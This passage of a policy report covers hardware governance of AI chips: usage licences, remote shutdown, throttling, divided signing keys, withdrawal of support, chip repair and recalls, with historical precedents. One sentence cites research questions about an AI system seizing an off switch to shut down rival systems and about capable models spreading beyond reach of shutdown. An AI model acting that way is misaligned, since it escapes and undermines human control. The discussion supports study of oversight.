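The stock of AI chips also grows much faster than weapons stocks did. The Washington treaty allowed navies to replace a capital ship after 20 years and stopped most new construction for ten years. The INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention banned production altogether. If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will grow by about 37% in the 120 days the draft treaty allows for a first register. It would grow almost 18-fold in the three years the INF Treaty allowed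 for destruction. A chip treaty would have to control new production from the start, or most of the chips in use would soon be outside its baseline.

### Why model weights are different

All the methods of removing weapons rely on each destroyed weapon leaving one fewer. They are of little use for published models, which anyone can copy again. A state could not make a baseline declaration either, since nobody knows how many copies exist.

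The closest precedent for released model weights is South Africa's nuclear weapons records. According to the PNNL interviews, inspectors trucked the remaining records into the desert and burned them, but the official who led the team admitted that they could not rule out other copies. Kelley adds that the engineers who dismantled the programme paid "little or no attention to computers and computer codes", and that some rewrote documents to preserve knowledge for commercial use. Released weights would probably be harder to eliminate, because the South African records were secret and held by one cooperative government.

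A ban on possession or use does not depend on a baseline count of existing stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to make it a crime for anyone in its territory to make, keep or use chemical weapons. A government could similarly prohibit keeping or running a particular model, and the ban would apply to copies made years later. But the government would have to find offenders through ordinary police work.

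## Can chips already in use be switched off from a distance?

Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, and no government is known to be able to switch off AI chips that customers already own. Chipmakers could probably update the firmware on many recent chips so that each chip stops working unless its owner keeps renewing a permission. The maker would have to digitally sign the update, and the owner would have to install it. Stronger locks need new chip designs, and the new chips would take years to replace those now in use.

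### Commands, licences, movement locks and throttling

Engineers say a control "fails open" if the chip keeps running after losing contact and "fails safe" if it stops. "Safe" here means safe for the regulator, since a sudden stop could be dangerous for a hospital that relied on the chip.

| Method | What stops or slows the chip | What happens if the chip is offline |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | It receives a signed order to shut down | Fails open |
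| Usage licence | Its permitted amount of work runs out | Fails safe once the allowance is gone |
| Movement lock with its own sensor | The sensor detects that someone has moved it | Fails safe while the sensor has power |
| Location lock using timed replies | It cannot show that it is near an approved place | Depends on whether the rule treats silence as a breach |
| Throttling | Any of the above, but the chip slows instead of stopping | Depends on the trigger |

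A stop command is the easiest method to understand and the least useful against smugglers. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. A usage licence avoids this problem because the chip stops working unless the regulator renews its permission.

Location locks build on the timed replies that regulators could use to find chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes guarding AI chips as states guard enriched uranium, suggests that a chip could disable itself if the timings showed that it had crossed an unauthorised border. It also suggests adding accelerometers, which would work without a connection, but makers would have to fit them at the end of manufacturing.

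Any of these controls can throttle a chip instead of shutting it down. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that an expired licence could leave a chip running at reduced capacity, or restrict only one function, such as moving data to and from memory.

### How a usage licence works

The most detailed design for existing chips comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Each licence is a small file that a regulator signs with a secret key. The chip handles it as follows:

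1. When the chip starts up, or when its last allowance runs out, it looks for an unused licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence carries its own device number, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. It permanently records the licence as used and adds the permitted amount of work to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until it finds another valid licence.

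Petrie measures work in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations, and gives the example of a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so that licence would last about a week of continuous use. The chip does not need an internet connection, because its owner can receive the licence file by email and carry it into the data centre. Clusters that operators deliberately keep offline could therefore comply with this scheme, but not with timed location checks.

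How quickly a regulator could stop existing chips depends partly on how much spare permanent memory they have. A chip must keep a record of used licences in memory that its owner can't rewrite, and Petrie guesses that current chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence uses one bit and a chip has 100 to spare, each licence has to last 18 days on average to cover five years, or 36 days if the chip has only 50. A regulator that stopped issuing licences might wait weeks for the chips to halt. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to request fresh approval each time it starts up, which is more complicated but needs no permanent record.

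Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could issue new licences only after remote attestation proved that the chip had used its earlier ones.

### What an update could do for chips already sold

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several ways of adding such controls. The paper is part of a project commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. The project's full design places a small "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure that detects tampering. The processor would check what the chip was doing and could block work that broke an agreed rule.

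Existing chips lack that hardware, but they already contain small general-purpose processors that manage the main processor. Nvidia's chips reportedly have between 10 and 40 each. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware for components like these could make a chip require occasional authorisation from its maker or a regulator. The regulator could also restrict how owners use their chips by making each renewal depend on evidence about past use, such as logs showing that the owner had not trained a model above some limit.

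Ordinary software would be easier to write, but it could only produce evidence, not stop an owner from running different software. Technicians could also replace a part of the server, such as the network card, with one that contains a guarantee processor. Another company could make that card without the chipmaker's help. But somebody would have to open every server, and an attacker could separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one.

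A government could not write the update itself, because it would lack the maker's signature and the secret details of the chip's design. Petrie and Aarne note that several companies make components on each board, so a regulator might not need the main designer's help.

Getting owners to install the update is harder. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them to, make installation a condition of easier approval for future purchases, or let makers require it to keep a warranty valid. Nvidia has begun to use this kind of pressure for its monitoring tool, which Martin reports it will require foreign neoclouds to run. After the update, a counter in the chip would have to prevent the owner from restoring older firmware, and remote attestation could prove that the counter had moved.

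A licence system has no effect on a chip whose holder never installs the update, so it cannot stop chips already smuggled into China. If honest owners install the update, it could keep their chips from being useful to someone else later. If an updated server disappeared from a warehouse in Malaysia, the regulator would stop renewing its licences, and the buyer's machine would stop working within a few weeks.

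Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that deployment was possible within a year. These were rough estimates made without access to the chips' internal designs. They leave out the time governments would need to pass a law and owners would need to install the update.

Nvidia's restriction on its own products shows how such a project can go wrong. In 2021 the company limited how fast new gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, to keep miners from buying up the supply. It did not apply the limit to cards it had already sold. Within weeks of launching the first restricted card, it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by the following year miners could buy or download software that got around it on other models. Petrie thinks a licence system would be simpler to build because the chip would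 not have to tell one kind of work from another, but warns that one flawed release with a valid signature could remain usable indefinitely on chips whose owners had not updated since.

Firmware also offers limited protection against people who can take the hardware apart. Petrie expects physical attacks to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That may be enough to deter owners who fear getting caught. A government that openly unlocked chips on its own territory would not have that fear, and it would have far more time and money.

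### Locks built into new chips

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to withstand those attackers by spreading the lock across the chip. A chip would contain thousands of separate "security blocks", each controlling a small but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block would generate a random number, wait for an authoriser to sign it, and then work only until the authorised allowance ran out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

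The locks would take up little space on the chip. Petrie estimates that each block needs under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Running the service that signs the permissions would be a bigger job. With 1,000 blocks per chip and two permissions a day for each block, a million chips would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. If the service failed for longer than the permissions lasted, every chip that depended on it would stop.

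Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing chips instead. They simulated an Nvidia A100 and reduced its access to the fast memory that feeds its calculations. The most effective changes cut the chip's speed by about 80%, and it settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second. Shrinking one memory store made the chip much slower at reading a prompt but hardly affected how fast it wrote an answer, while adding a delay to the same store had the opposite effect.

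Slowing a chip would cause less disruption than stopping it and would give investigators time, but it would leave a determined user with a fifth of the original capacity. Under the assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a thousand H100s would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. With throttling, they would need 60 days if training slowed as much as the simulated work, which did not include training.

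Both designs must be built into new chips, so they would spread only as owners bought those chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers need one to four years to add such hardware to all the leading designs, and that older chips then remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If makers started now, the change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total and be complete between 2030 and 2034, though older chips would still be doing less demanding work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and finds that built-in enforcement is among the least mature. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread widely.

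If the world's stock of computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and the new designs take two years, then by the time the first locked chip goes on sale there will be almost seven times as much unlocked capacity as there is today.

### What happened when makers locked other equipment

Machine tools are the closest precedent for a lock that works offline. The most precise ones can cut parts for missiles and uranium centrifuges, so governments control their export. Some makers, including the Japanese-German company DMG Mori, fit a device that locks the machine if somebody moves it, and only the maker can unlock it. Even an honest owner who wants to rearrange a factory has to ask the maker. Since 2022, journalists and Ukrainian researchers have nevertheless found Japanese and European machine tools in Russian arms factories. These finds do not show how often the locks failed, because some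 of the machines had no lock or were already in Russia before the invasion.

In spring 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some of it travelled more than 1,000 km to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start the harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely. A contact of the dealer said the thieves were looking for help bypassing the lock, but could sell the machines for parts anyway. The lock made the theft much less profitable but did not bring anything back. An AI chip is worth less in pieces than a harvester, so being left with only the parts would be a bigger loss to a smuggler.

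SpaceX has gone further with Starlink, its satellite internet service, because it controls the network as well as the equipment. In October 2025 it said it had cut off more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar, where it had no licence to operate. The centres' operators had already been using the service for months and could still use other internet connections.

In February 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX switched to an approved list that allowed only registered Starlink terminals to work in Ukraine. Russian troops had been using smuggled terminals to fly drones and coordinate units, and many lost their connections within days. Some Ukrainian units that had not registered their own terminals in time also lost theirs. The approved list worked far better than hunting for individual terminals because unknown devices stay off unless somebody approves them. An expiring licence works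 better than a stop command for the same reason.

Starlink is an optimistic comparison, though. A terminal is useless without the satellites, so SpaceX can cut it off without altering it. An AI chip in a private data centre doesn't depend on a service like that, so a regulator would have to change the chip to create that dependence.

### Nvidia, China and the danger of a single key

On 31 July 2025, China summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "back door", a hidden way in. About two weeks earlier, the American government had agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China, and American politicians had been calling for tracking features. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer and a former American government cybersecurity official, wrote the company's public reply, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*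 (2025). Press reports said that Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and that Nvidia asked suppliers to pause production. China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so fear of a back door may not have been the main reason. But the episode shows that a chipmaker can lose sales because buyers suspect a switch, even if no switch exists.

Reber's reply, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Its main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the American government promoted in 1993 that gave officials a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government eventually dropped the plan. Nvidia accepts optional software that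 the user controls, such as a feature that lets owners wipe a lost phone.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose controls that might deter foreign customers, but even advocates of tracking share its opposition to kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* repeats the company's slogan with approval and stresses that the act would not require a kill switch.

Much of Nvidia's argument concerns secret controls, and that part does not apply to a licence system that buyers know about and can inspect. The worry about a single point of failure does apply, but the danger depends on the type of control. A thief who stole the key to a stop command could shut chips down, whereas one who stole a regulator's licensing key could issue permissions, which would defeat the control but leave the chips running. Petrie also warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of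 the licensing key, nobody could issue licences and the chips would stop for good. Makers' firmware-signing keys are already valuable to thieves, since a false update with a genuine signature could do almost anything to a chip whose owner installed it.

The rightful key-holder could also abuse the power to switch off chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much control over chips could hinder legitimate business or restrict personal freedoms. A foreign government would have reason to fear that Washington might switch off the chips its banks and hospitals depend on during a trade dispute. A reported Starlink outage gives this concern some support. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022, disrupting troops' communications, although SpaceX disputed the report.

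### Several key-holders, narrow triggers and disclosure

The usual reply to the risk of a single key is to divide the power to sign. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction such as two-thirds of them. The choice of fraction involves a trade-off, because a rule that makes licences harder to forge also makes them easier to block:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Keys the system can lose and still work | Holders who can stop chips by refusing |
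|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Requiring three of five protects against theft and loss, and no single government could use the switch to threaten others. The protection against such threats would be weaker if three of the five were close allies.

Narrow triggers would reduce the harm from a mistake or an abuse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a chip might need a licence only for work above a computing threshold. Rules could also protect some workloads from ever being blocked, so that a hospital's small cluster would keep running whatever happened to the keys. By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chips could deactivate themselves in response to "suspicious activity", a trigger too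 vague for honest users to predict when their chips would stop.

The quick firmware option is badly suited to narrow triggers because it counts clock cycles and cannot distinguish a hospital's work from an illegal training run. Later updates could add finer rules, but the first version on existing chips would be the least selective. Regulators could partly compensate by issuing long licences to low-risk owners, though this would slow a shutdown in an emergency.

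Petrie and colleagues would address the fear of hidden functions by making the guarantee processor's design open source and letting outsiders compare finished chips with it. That is realistic for a small new processor, but new firmware on an existing chip with a secret design would be harder to audit, so foreign owners would have to take more on trust.

Some risks remain even with all these safeguards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists research questions that include how to secure an off switch against hackers and against an AI system that might use it to shut down competing systems, and how far capable models could spread before switching off chips was no longer a workable response.

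### A switch held by rival states

If chips in two rival states needed signatures from both states to run, either state could halt AI work in both countries. Neither would have to trust the other's promise to stop. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar for extreme cases, in which chips would need several states' approval for certain steps, such as a large new training run. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states may already threaten to sabotage rivals' most dangerous AI projects through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. A shared switch would let a state stop a project without such attacks.

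It would also give each government leverage over the other. During a crisis over Taiwan, for example, either could stop the other's commercial AI services by refusing to sign, though this would also stop its own. The harm would be uneven, because the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Limiting the switch to large training runs would remove most of this leverage, if chips could reliably distinguish training from other work.

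Existing chips could not support such an arrangement, because China would have to trust proprietary American firmware and each state would physically control the chips on its own territory. A government that wanted to break the agreement could openly have its engineers remove the locks. Petrie and Aarne therefore want enclosures that permanently disable a chip when someone tampers with it. Ansari considers that standard unrealistic against a state and would settle for hardware that reveals tampering, as the IAEA's seals do. Seals would not stop a breach, but with frequent enough inspections, the other state would learn of it before its rival had unlocked enough chips to matter.

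## What happens when updates, repair and support are withdrawn?

A government that cannot switch off a chip may still be able to stop its maker from supporting it, without having to find or handle the chip. The chip keeps working, but its flaws go unfixed, worn parts are not replaced and new software stops running on it. Software companies have ended support for popular products many times, and since 2022 the United States has cut off servicing for many chip-making machines in China. Owners usually kept using what they had for years, unless they both depended heavily on the supplier and had an alternative.

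### Why a working product gets worse

People keep finding flaws in software, and after the maker stops issuing patches, new flaws stay unfixed. Patches for a newer version can add to the danger, because attackers compare the code before and after a patch to see what it fixed, then look for the same flaw in the old version. Other companies also stop testing their products with the old version. Hardware, unlike software, wears out, so its owner also needs spare parts and people who know how to fit them.

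The speed of this decline varies widely. An antivirus program needs descriptions of new malware every day, while a computer that runs one old program on a closed network may need nothing for a decade.

### Windows users mostly stayed

Microsoft ended free support for Windows XP in April 2014. Net Applications, a company that measured web traffic, put XP's share of desktop computers at about 28% the month before and 17% a year later. Some large customers paid for continued support, including the British government, which spent £5.5 million on an extra year of patches.

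Microsoft did not keep to its own deadline for ending Windows XP support. Three weeks after the deadline, it gave XP users a free emergency patch for its web browser. In May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware spread to more than 200,000 computers, it gave them another free patch, which it had already written for customers who paid for extended support. Suppliers have good reason to make such exceptions, because unsupported machines can spread infections to other people's computers, but each exception gives users a reason to expect another.

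Most WannaCry victims were not using Windows XP. Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the infected health service devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched two months earlier, but hospitals had not installed the patch. Continued support does little to protect devices whose owners don't install the updates.

Windows 10 has followed a similar path since Microsoft ended free support in October 2025. StatCounter, which estimates shares from website visits, put Windows 10 at 29.8% of Windows desktops in July 2026, down from 42.9% a year earlier (DoNews, *Win11全球桌面市占率达68.93%居首*). *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) gives a lower figure, 16.9%, presumably from a different sample. It also reports that the average Windows 10 machine had about three times as many known, unfixed vulnerabilities as a Windows 11 machine, and that people were switching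 more slowly than before.

Price seems to have done more than security risk to make people leave Windows 10. Microsoft charges businesses $61 per computer for the first year of extra security updates and doubles the price each year, for up to three years. In October 2026, as the second year began, Hale's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (2026) attributed a new wave of switching mainly to the rising cost of staying on Windows 10.

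### An end date built into the product

Adobe went further with Flash, a program that played animations and video on web pages. In 2017 it announced that it would end support in December 2020, and it built a date check into later versions that blocked all content from 12 January 2021. The check worked without a network connection, like an expiring usage licence.

By then few people needed Flash. Google said the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a page with Flash each day had fallen from 80% in 2014 to 17% in 2017, because browsers could play video without it. The long notice and the free replacement ended most use of Flash, and the date check dealt with what remained.

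Some remaining users got around Flash's end date. A railway depot in Dalian, China, lost its system for viewing train schedules when the date arrived, and staff restored it within a day by installing an older version of Flash that had no date check. South Africa's tax authority released its own browser so people could keep using its Flash forms. An end date only stops owners who cannot go back to earlier software, which is why designs for chip licences include a counter that blocks older firmware.

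### A ban that replaced the product

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, citing the risk that Moscow could exploit it. Sales to new customers had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September. People who kept using the software faced no penalty, but without updates it would have stopped recognising the latest malware within weeks.

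Kaspersky arranged for another company's product, UltraAV, to replace its own for its roughly one million American customers. In September many Windows users found that Kaspersky had removed itself and installed UltraAV. Kaspersky had emailed customers to promise continuous protection, but some said nobody had told them that a new program would be installed without their consent.

Few withdrawals of support have ended the use of a product so quickly. This one cost the government almost nothing, whereas replacing Chinese telecoms equipment took large public subsidies. It worked because the product was useless without daily updates, a substitute was ready and the supplier cooperated. The supplier's deep access to users' machines also let it replace software on them at will, which was close to what the Commerce Department had feared.

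### Deleting software from other people's machines

American courts have sometimes let officials act directly. PlugX is a spying program that hackers working for the Chinese government placed on large numbers of computers. Infected machines regularly contacted a server for instructions. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over that server's internet address and found that PlugX had a built-in command that made it delete itself.

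French police worked with the FBI, which tested the command for removing the PlugX malware to check that it affected nothing else. Starting in August 2024, a federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants allowing agents to send the command to computers in the United States. By January 2025 the agents had removed PlugX from about 4,258 of them, and the FBI notified the owners through their internet providers.

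The PlugX operation is a limited model for AI chips. The malware requested instructions and had a delete command, whereas a cluster that its owner keeps offline would never request instructions. Agents were also removing something the owners did not want, so the warrants are weak evidence of whether a court would let officials disable a chip that its owner relies on.

### Ending service for chip-making machines

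The closest case to AI chips is the equipment used to make them. A chip factory, or fab, uses machines to print, etch and coat silicon wafers, and engineers have to constantly calibrate the machines and replace their parts. In October 2022 the United States restricted Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs, including work on machines that the fabs already owned. Because the restriction applied to repairs, it covered equipment that earlier export rules had missed.

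Within days, three American suppliers were withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. YMTC is China's leading maker of flash memory, which stores data in phones and servers. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reports that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers anywhere in China. Sources told the South China Morning Post that YMTC began working with Chinese firms on substitutes for parts that wear out, such as the chucks that hold wafers in place.

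The Chinese memory maker YMTC lost market share under US sanctions and then recovered. Its share of the world market had passed 5% by 2023 but was below that in the second quarter of 2025, according to TechInsights figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's premier memory-maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions*. Its machines were ageing, and it had to take engineers off research to adjust them. TechNode's *YMTC NAND market share climbs to 13% as global competition intensifies* (2026) reports a rise from 8% to 13% in a year. The size of the recovery is uncertain, because one count had YMTC below 5% at roughly the time another had it at 8%. The share clearly rose, though, since Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time* puts it at 14%.

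YMTC lost servicing at the same time as it was banned from buying new American machines, so we can't separate the effects of the two in its case. Demand also helped the company, as AI servers were buying nearly half of all flash memory in 2026. But YMTC survived four years without American engineers, and the ban gave it a reason to stop needing them. Wang (2026) reports in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* that the company wants domestic suppliers to provide as much as 70% of the equipment in its fourth factory. Its most advanced memory still depends on foreign machines, according to Li (2026) in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

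### The gap in the servicing ban

The United States acted without matching rules from its allies. The Netherlands has restricted exports of some chip-printing machines since 2023, and Japan has its own export limits, but both largely allow their companies to keep servicing machines in China, as Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Congress in November 2025. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) describes Dutch and Japanese suppliers with staff on site at fabs run by Huawei and by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. China could therefore keep making chips at 7 nanometres, the process behind its best AI chips. American suppliers also lost business, as ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from 2022 to 2024 from Chinese customers that American firms could not supply.

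China now has far more chipmaking machines that need servicing. McGuire reports that it bought 90 of ASML's deep-ultraviolet immersion machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. These machines print the finest patterns China can achieve, because ASML has never sold it the more advanced extreme-ultraviolet type. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep them running without ASML, and that a servicing ban would degrade its 7-nanometre production.

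Predictions vary on how soon the chipmaking machines would become unusable. Some experts cited in ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* say the machines would be inoperable within a year, while FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants the ban, says it could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk doubts the fabs would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers locally, and those engineers could stay and work for the fabs. Parts would be harder to replace, particularly the lasers in printing machines, although a Chinese company makes some and unauthorised suppliers sell copies of others. Chinese etching and coating machines are already nearly good enough to replace foreign ones, but China has no equivalent for the printing machines.

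The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would close the gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would require a licence for all servicing at key Chinese fabs. Allies would have 240 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible 60-day extension, before the United States applied its own rules to their companies. The bill's Senate sponsors proposed giving allies 150 days. The House version would expire after five years. It acknowledges that China might use any delay to stockpile equipment.

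The bill's first version set a presumption of denial for servicing licences. Tom's Hardware reports that the sponsors softened this in April. The change may make little difference, because a later clause in the House text requires officials to certify that they review servicing and export applications "under the same standard", and export applications face a presumption of denial.

The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach over foreign companies "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in opposing the limits, since it earned nearly a third of its 2025 revenue in China, but YMTC's purchasing plans support Dassen's point. The bill may not pass this year. Senator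 Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said that Congress might leave it out of the annual defence bill and return to it in 2027 (IO+, 8 December 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*).

### What an AI chip still needs from its maker

An AI chip depends on its maker less than a printing machine does. The table describes Nvidia's chips, which have the largest market.

| What the owner needs | Who can provide it | If Nvidia withdraws |
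|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Only Nvidia can sign it | The chip runs on its last version, with any flaws |
| Drivers and CUDA, Nvidia's programming software | Nvidia, but old copies keep working | No speed improvements; newer programs eventually drop the chip |
| Tools for building models, such as PyTorch | Open-source developers | Little change at first |
| Free replacement of faulty chips | Nvidia, usually for three years | The owner pays for repairs |
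| Fans, memory and circuit-board repairs | Nvidia or independent workshops | Workshops carry on, partly with salvaged parts |

Nvidia already stops supporting old chips as a normal part of its business. In 2025 a new version of CUDA dropped support for the V100, eight years after the chip's launch. Owners could keep using the previous version, so their chips went on working.

Owners miss out on further speed gains when the software stops improving. In 2023 Nvidia said that a new library had roughly doubled the H100's speed at running one language model. But skilled users can write their own software. DeepSeek, for example, published its own fast routines for H100-type chips in February 2025.

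Hardware faults are harder to work around, but Chinese firms repair them. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters investigation published by BNN Bloomberg, found around a dozen firms there fixing banned Nvidia chips by July 2025. One said it repaired up to 500 a month and had a test room for 256 servers. Another could repair 200 a month. Buying, selling and repairing the chips is legal in China, but American law stops Nvidia from repairing them. Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted chips without its approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

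The larger firm charged $1,400 to $2,800 to repair each chip, or 4–8% of the H100's release price. An owner who cannot legally buy a replacement will readily pay that, just as owners of old cars repair them when new ones become expensive.

The industry's capacity was a tighter constraint than its prices. If all 12 firms matched the largest, they could repair 72,000 chips a year. Repairers said a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs fixing. On that basis, the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought to China would need between 93,000 and 233,000 repairs a year once they had all been in use for a while. The workshops could have met between a third and three-quarters of that demand. They have probably expanded since, and owners can also take parts from dead chips. Withdrawing repair from smuggled chips therefore seems to raise costs and shrink the stock gradually,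 without making it unusable.

### Cutting updates can also cut off control

If a government ordered Nvidia to stop updating some owners' chips, it would lose the chance to add location checks or usage licences to those chips, and it would leave security holes open. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described a flaw in Nvidia software that cloud companies use to run several customers' jobs on one machine. A customer could exploit it to take over the whole server. Criminals could steal models or computing time from unpatched clusters, which would work against the government's aim of controlling AI chips.

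The opposite approach is to offer updates only to owners who accept the controls. But if security fixes come bundled with tracking, owners who object to the tracking will skip both. When Microsoft used Windows' update system to push people towards Windows 10 in 2015 and 2016, some users turned off updates altogether. It would be safer to give everyone security fixes and require location checks only for warranties, faster software and access to new chips.

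Withdrawing support, like the monitoring tool that Nvidia requires of its partners, would work best on cloud companies that keep buying new chips, because they can replace old ones and their customers expect secure, supported machines. It would give a government no extra power over Google, which designs its own chips and writes their software, though the US government could regulate Google directly. Holders of smuggled chips in China have already lost official support, and further cuts would mostly lead them to rely more on repair shops or buy from Huawei.

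Companies that release model weights have even less support to withdraw, because independent developers maintain the programs that run the models. If a company stopped supporting its model, most users would notice only that no new version had appeared.

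## What does it take to recall, buy back or replace hardware?

When a maker stops supporting a chip, the owner still has it. A recall goes further by ordering or inviting owners to return, replace or stop using items they already have. Companies and governments have recalled phones, cars, guns and network equipment, and the share that owners returned or fixed has ranged from about 6% to 96%. Much of the difference comes from whether the organiser knows who the owners are, and from what owners gain or lose by responding.

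### Four forms of recall

| Form | What the owner must do | Who pays | What happens to an owner who does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety recall | Usually nothing; the seller must offer a repair, replacement or refund | The seller | Keeps the faulty item, normally without penalty |
| Compulsory surrender | Hand the item in by a deadline | The state, if it offers compensation | Commits an offence by keeping the item |
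| Voluntary purchase | Nothing | The buyer, often a government | Keeps the item lawfully |
| Funded replacement | Remove the item and install an approved one | The state, up to a limit | Gets no money, and may lose other public funding |

Safety recalls of consumer goods reach few of the people who own them. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that recalls dealt with about 65% of faulty products overall, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had. Most of the other products were still in warehouses and shops. When companies contacted buyers directly, about half responded. Car recalls do better because governments register the owners. The US Government Accountability Office found that owners took in an average of 65% of recalled vehicles for repair between 2000 and 2008.

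Samsung did better still with the Galaxy Note 7, whose batteries caught fire in 2016. It offered customers a refund or another phone, and the US government banned the Note 7 from aircraft. By December, American customers had returned more than 93% of the phones. Samsung and the mobile networks then used an update to stop the remaining ones from charging, and in January 2017 Samsung reported that customers worldwide had returned 96%.

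A recall of AI chips would start with worse information about who owns them, because Nvidia often knows only which server assembler or distributor it supplied. Owners would also have less reason to respond than Samsung's customers, who were giving up a dangerous phone. A company that returned its H100s to satisfy a regulator would be giving up chips that worked.

### Two national gun buybacks

Australia required gun owners to surrender newly banned weapons and paid them for doing so. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania in April 1996, the federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, along with pump-action shotguns. By the end of September 1997 owners had handed in about 640,000 guns for roughly A$304 million, or A$475 each. The government funded the scheme with a one-year increase in the levy that supports public health insurance.

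The economists Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill estimated that Australia's gun buyback removed about a fifth of all the guns in the country. The share of banned guns it removed is harder to establish, because several states had never registered rifles and shotguns. The government therefore had to reach many owners through advertising. The Australian National Audit Office's *Gun Buy Back Scheme* treated the contract for that campaign as one of its three main subjects.

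New Zealand ran a similar scheme after a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in March 2019. Police paid up to 95% of a gun's listed price, depending on its condition, and anyone who kept a banned gun after 20 December 2019 risked prison. The *Auditor-General's overview* gives a provisional count of 61,332 guns that police collected and destroyed or that approved gunsmiths modified to meet the new rules. Owners kept the modified guns. People who wanted to keep using banned guns for a specific legal purpose also filed 1,750 applications. A chip rule could offer a similar choice by letting owners install a usage licence instead of giving up the chip.

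To collect the guns, police held 605 local events and accepted guns at 43 dealers' shops, according to the Office of the Auditor-General. Administration cost as much as NZ$35 million, against a forecast of NZ$18 million, according to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police, but cost blowout* (2020). The NZ Herald put expected compensation at about NZ$120 million. Together, these come to about NZ$2,500 per gun, though some of the money paid for magazines and parts.

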